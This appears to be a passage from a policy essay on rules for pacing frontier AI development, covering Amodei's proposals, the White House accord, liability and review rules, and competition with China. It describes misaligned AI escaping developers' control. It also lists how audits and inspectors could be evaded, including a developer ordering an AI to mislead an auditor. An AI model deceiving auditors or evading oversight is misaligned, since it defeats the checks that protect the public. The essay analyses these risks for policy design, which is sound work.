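Requiring more safety research helps less than one might expect because the labs in the model respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves nothing for customers. Real labs would probably respond less strongly, since the model's labs lose no income when they stop serving customers. If every lab spent 25% on safety and a common rule also limited speed, the risk would fall to 4.1%.

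One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own slowdown. The risk would have been about 61% if its rivals had not responded, and their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

The paper also finds that if each lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would slow down as much as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance every lab's AI, so each lab would take all the added danger into account. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some results. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the findings too.

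These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Gan assumes the danger is misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes their control. If AI were corrigible, much of this danger would disappear, and the labs would have less reason to want a common rule. With a full-speed risk of 5%, a month of joint delay at racing speed would lower the hazard by only about 0.003, barely more than the labs would lose by waiting. A government that also counted harm to everyone else could still want a strict limit.

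Corrigibility would also change how people need to use the time a delay provides. Delay helps in the model because safety research continues during it. Without that research, slower development would increase the risk, because people would be exposed to each stage for longer. If the remaining danger is that nobody checks what obedient AI does, a delay helps only if people use it to train reviewers and build better checks. Corrigibility also makes open publication look less attractive, because misuse would make up more of the remaining danger and published findings could help criminals.

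### Amodei's plan

On 12 September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps to slow AI progress without halting it. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent anyone could verify compliance.

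The September plan is strongest on how a breach would be noticed. Evaluators who work inside a company can see how it trains a model, not just the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. But evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, while the limit on progress had no number and depended on other companies and governments.

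Other companies quickly supported the plan, but in different ways. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which endorsed no specific policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That limit would be much weaker, because a company could still use the unreleased AI to build the next one.

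On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can help build its successors, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one without matching safety improvements could not go ahead. Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds, so nobody can yet say how much they would slow development.

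The limit on AI building its successors is more definite. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, but could use it for safety work. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares this limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, and says it would help keep people active in AI development.

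If a new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *D* days delays the next generation by *D*(1 − 1/*s*) days. A 75-day wait causes a delay of 12.5 days if the new model speeds up research by 20%, and 37.5 days if it doubles the speed. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI speeds up research most, which is sensible. Evaluators could check compliance from records of which model did which work, although they would have to decide what counts as safety research.

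Anthropic is testing a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to require. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. These are real sacrifices, but Anthropic could end them at any time without breaking any rule. Diario TI notes that Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

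It is too early to know whether rivals will respond to Anthropic's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of Amodei's essay. Google had finished these models before Anthropic announced the delay, so they are not evidence of how Google will react, but they do show how much one company can do while another waits.

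The promise to let evaluators in has also been hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are admitting evaluators but not giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. This matters for any rule on pace because a company would most likely not show evaluators a secret research project.

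### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, limits much less. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and an independent board committee will oversee the results.

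None of this limits the speed of development. The accord binds Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An auditor might notice a breach, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results.

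A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with growing calls for regulation. The accord does say it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

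On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and each company aims to have its board committee review compliance. The accord therefore had no results to assess in early December.

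Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. In his model, audits can help only by making labs do more safety research or do it better, and the labs respond by racing faster. For example, if each month of safety research taught labs 25% more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they sped up.

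This conclusion depends on the model having no auditor who finds a fault and no board that delays a release after hearing about it. OpenAI shelved an AI model in September because it failed the company's own tests, so better information can sometimes slow a company even without a speed limit. An audit helps most when the board already wants to be careful. If the board would rather not know, the accord needs a penalty or at least a duty to publish.

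### Rules on pace and rules on oversight

A limit on pace gives people time to prepare, but it doesn't make anyone read an insurer's decisions. Rules can also protect oversight directly by requiring human approval, setting a minimum time for review, or making firms pay for the harm they cause.

Take the earlier insurer, whose AI makes two $4,000 errors in 1,000 decisions a day. Careful review catches 80% of them but costs $6,000 a day, plus $1,000 in business lost to faster rivals. Suppose the insurer could also pay $1 per decision for a quick approval that takes seconds and catches 10% of errors. Its total daily cost under each rule would be:

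| Rule | No review | Quick approval | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8,000 | $8,200 | $8,600 |
| Human approval for every decision | Forbidden | $8,200 | $8,600 |
| Every insurer must hold decisions for a day | $8,000 | $8,200 | $7,600 |
| Insurer pays $500 more for each error | $9,000 | $9,100 | $8,800 |

Requiring human approval gives the insurer a reason to hire people who approve almost everything, and Anthropic's experiment with coding agents suggests that such people are easy to find. A minimum waiting time works better here because customers no longer gain by choosing a faster insurer, and careful review covers its own cost. Liability also works because it makes missed errors more expensive.

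But these results can change as AI improves. If the AI makes only one error a day, careful review costs the insurer $6,800 under the waiting rule, while no review costs $4,000. The insurer would drop review even though society would still gain $1,200 a day from it. For careful review to be worthwhile to the insurer, outsiders would have to recover at least 70% of their losses with the waiting rule, or 95% without it. The two rules therefore work better together, but they may still not be enough to keep careful review in place.

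A waiting time also delays the 998 or 999 decisions that were right. It would make more sense for refusals and large claims, where a mistake does the most damage and a day's delay matters less. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is a similar rule for a whole AI model, and it also gives people time to review without ensuring that they review carefully.

The most direct rule would require reviewers to catch a set share of errors that an inspector had planted. An insurer couldn't satisfy this rule by hiring people who just click "approve", because it tests whether reviewers catch errors. It costs more to enforce than a rule on the number of reviewers, and the planted errors have to resemble real ones. Outside testing serves a similar purpose for an AI developer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for published risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would make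 oversight easier to check without prescribing a speed.

Amodei wants liability to remain alongside regulation, so a company that obeyed the rules could still owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. That seems right for the largest harms, since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. For ordinary errors, liability has the advantage that a regulator doesn't need to know in advance how each firm should review its AI.

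Corrigibility makes it technically possible to comply with all these rules, but it leaves the overseer free to evade them:

| Rule | What corrigible AI makes possible | How its overseer could still defeat the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the pace of research | AI agents stop their research when the developer tells them to | Move the research to a place that inspectors don't visit |
| Waiting period for a new model | The model stays out of capability research for as long as the developer orders | Lift the order early, or call the work safety research |
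| Outside audit | The AI tells the developer honestly about its faults | Keep the answers from the auditor |
| Human approval | The AI waits for an answer and accepts a refusal | Hire people who approve everything |
| Minimum review time | The AI holds its decision until the time is up | Leave the decision unread until then |
| Liability | The AI helps to trace an error, and the firm can correct it | Settle cheaply, or go bankrupt before paying |

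Audits need particular care because a corrigible AI's honesty with its overseer may not extend to an auditor. The developer could order the AI to mislead the auditor, and it might obey. A law could make such an order an offence and require developers to let auditors question the AI directly. Even then, auditors would need to check its answers against the developer's records.

A regulator can test a rule before relying on it by having a few of a company's staff break it on purpose, under controlled conditions, and recording how long the evaluators take to notice. If the evaluators found six out of 20 staged breaches in the first month, and kept finding 30% of the remaining breaches each month, the average breach would last a little over three months. The penalty would have to exceed what a company could gain in that time. Real offenders would probably hide better than the staff did, so a penalty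 based on the test should be treated as a minimum.

### Antitrust, incumbents and foreign rivals

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly may look similar. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The signatories of the White House accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that this may also raise antitrust concerns.

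Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit themselves, so that companies wouldn't need to agree on one. American law already allows some cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials judge qualifying research ventures and work on standards by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks the law can distinguish a safety standard from an agreement on prices, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. As a precaution, companies could give their plans only to an independent evaluator, who would tell the others only whether each had complied.

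In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about rules the government had discussed with the largest ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told readers of Amodei's November essay that such rules would let incumbents "close the club behind them". According to Freedom Bunker, he also asked who would control the officials with the power to shut an AI down.

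Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms, such as a company that builds video tools, would avoid its costs. This exemption would help a newcomer about to catch up with the leaders less, because the costs would arrive just as it became a threat to them. The regulator could help by paying for newcomers' audits and by not letting the leading companies write the tests. On the power of officials, Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants clear procedures for blocking a model. A legislature could add a right of appeal.

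Safety and competition may also conflict. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore make AI safer even if it made the incumbents richer. Earlier models differ on the effect of extra competitors, so Gan's result is a poor reason to block them, but a regulator should not assume that promoting competition always improves safety.

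The hardest objection to a rule on pace concerns foreign rivals. The White House gave competition with China as its reason for rejecting a slowdown. Amodei also opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down while keeping the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of AI models.

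Whether this would work depends on how long the lead lasts. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose an American company trains three generations of AI a year, each of which speeds up research by 20%. A 75-day wait for each generation would set it back about 37 days a year, and a six-month lead would last nearly five years if China didn't slow down and nothing else changed. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the lead would last only about 20 months. A government could therefore introduce a moderate rule now and use the time to seek an agreement with China, but it couldn't keep a strict rule for long without one.

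Rules on oversight are less exposed to foreign competition when they apply to everyone who sells in a country. If a country requires every insurer selling policies there to review its refusals, a foreign insurer gains nothing from weaker rules at home. This doesn't help with research in another country's laboratories or with its weapons. Even there, the United States and China have taken a small step. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could at least give each side practice in telling the other when something has gone wrong.
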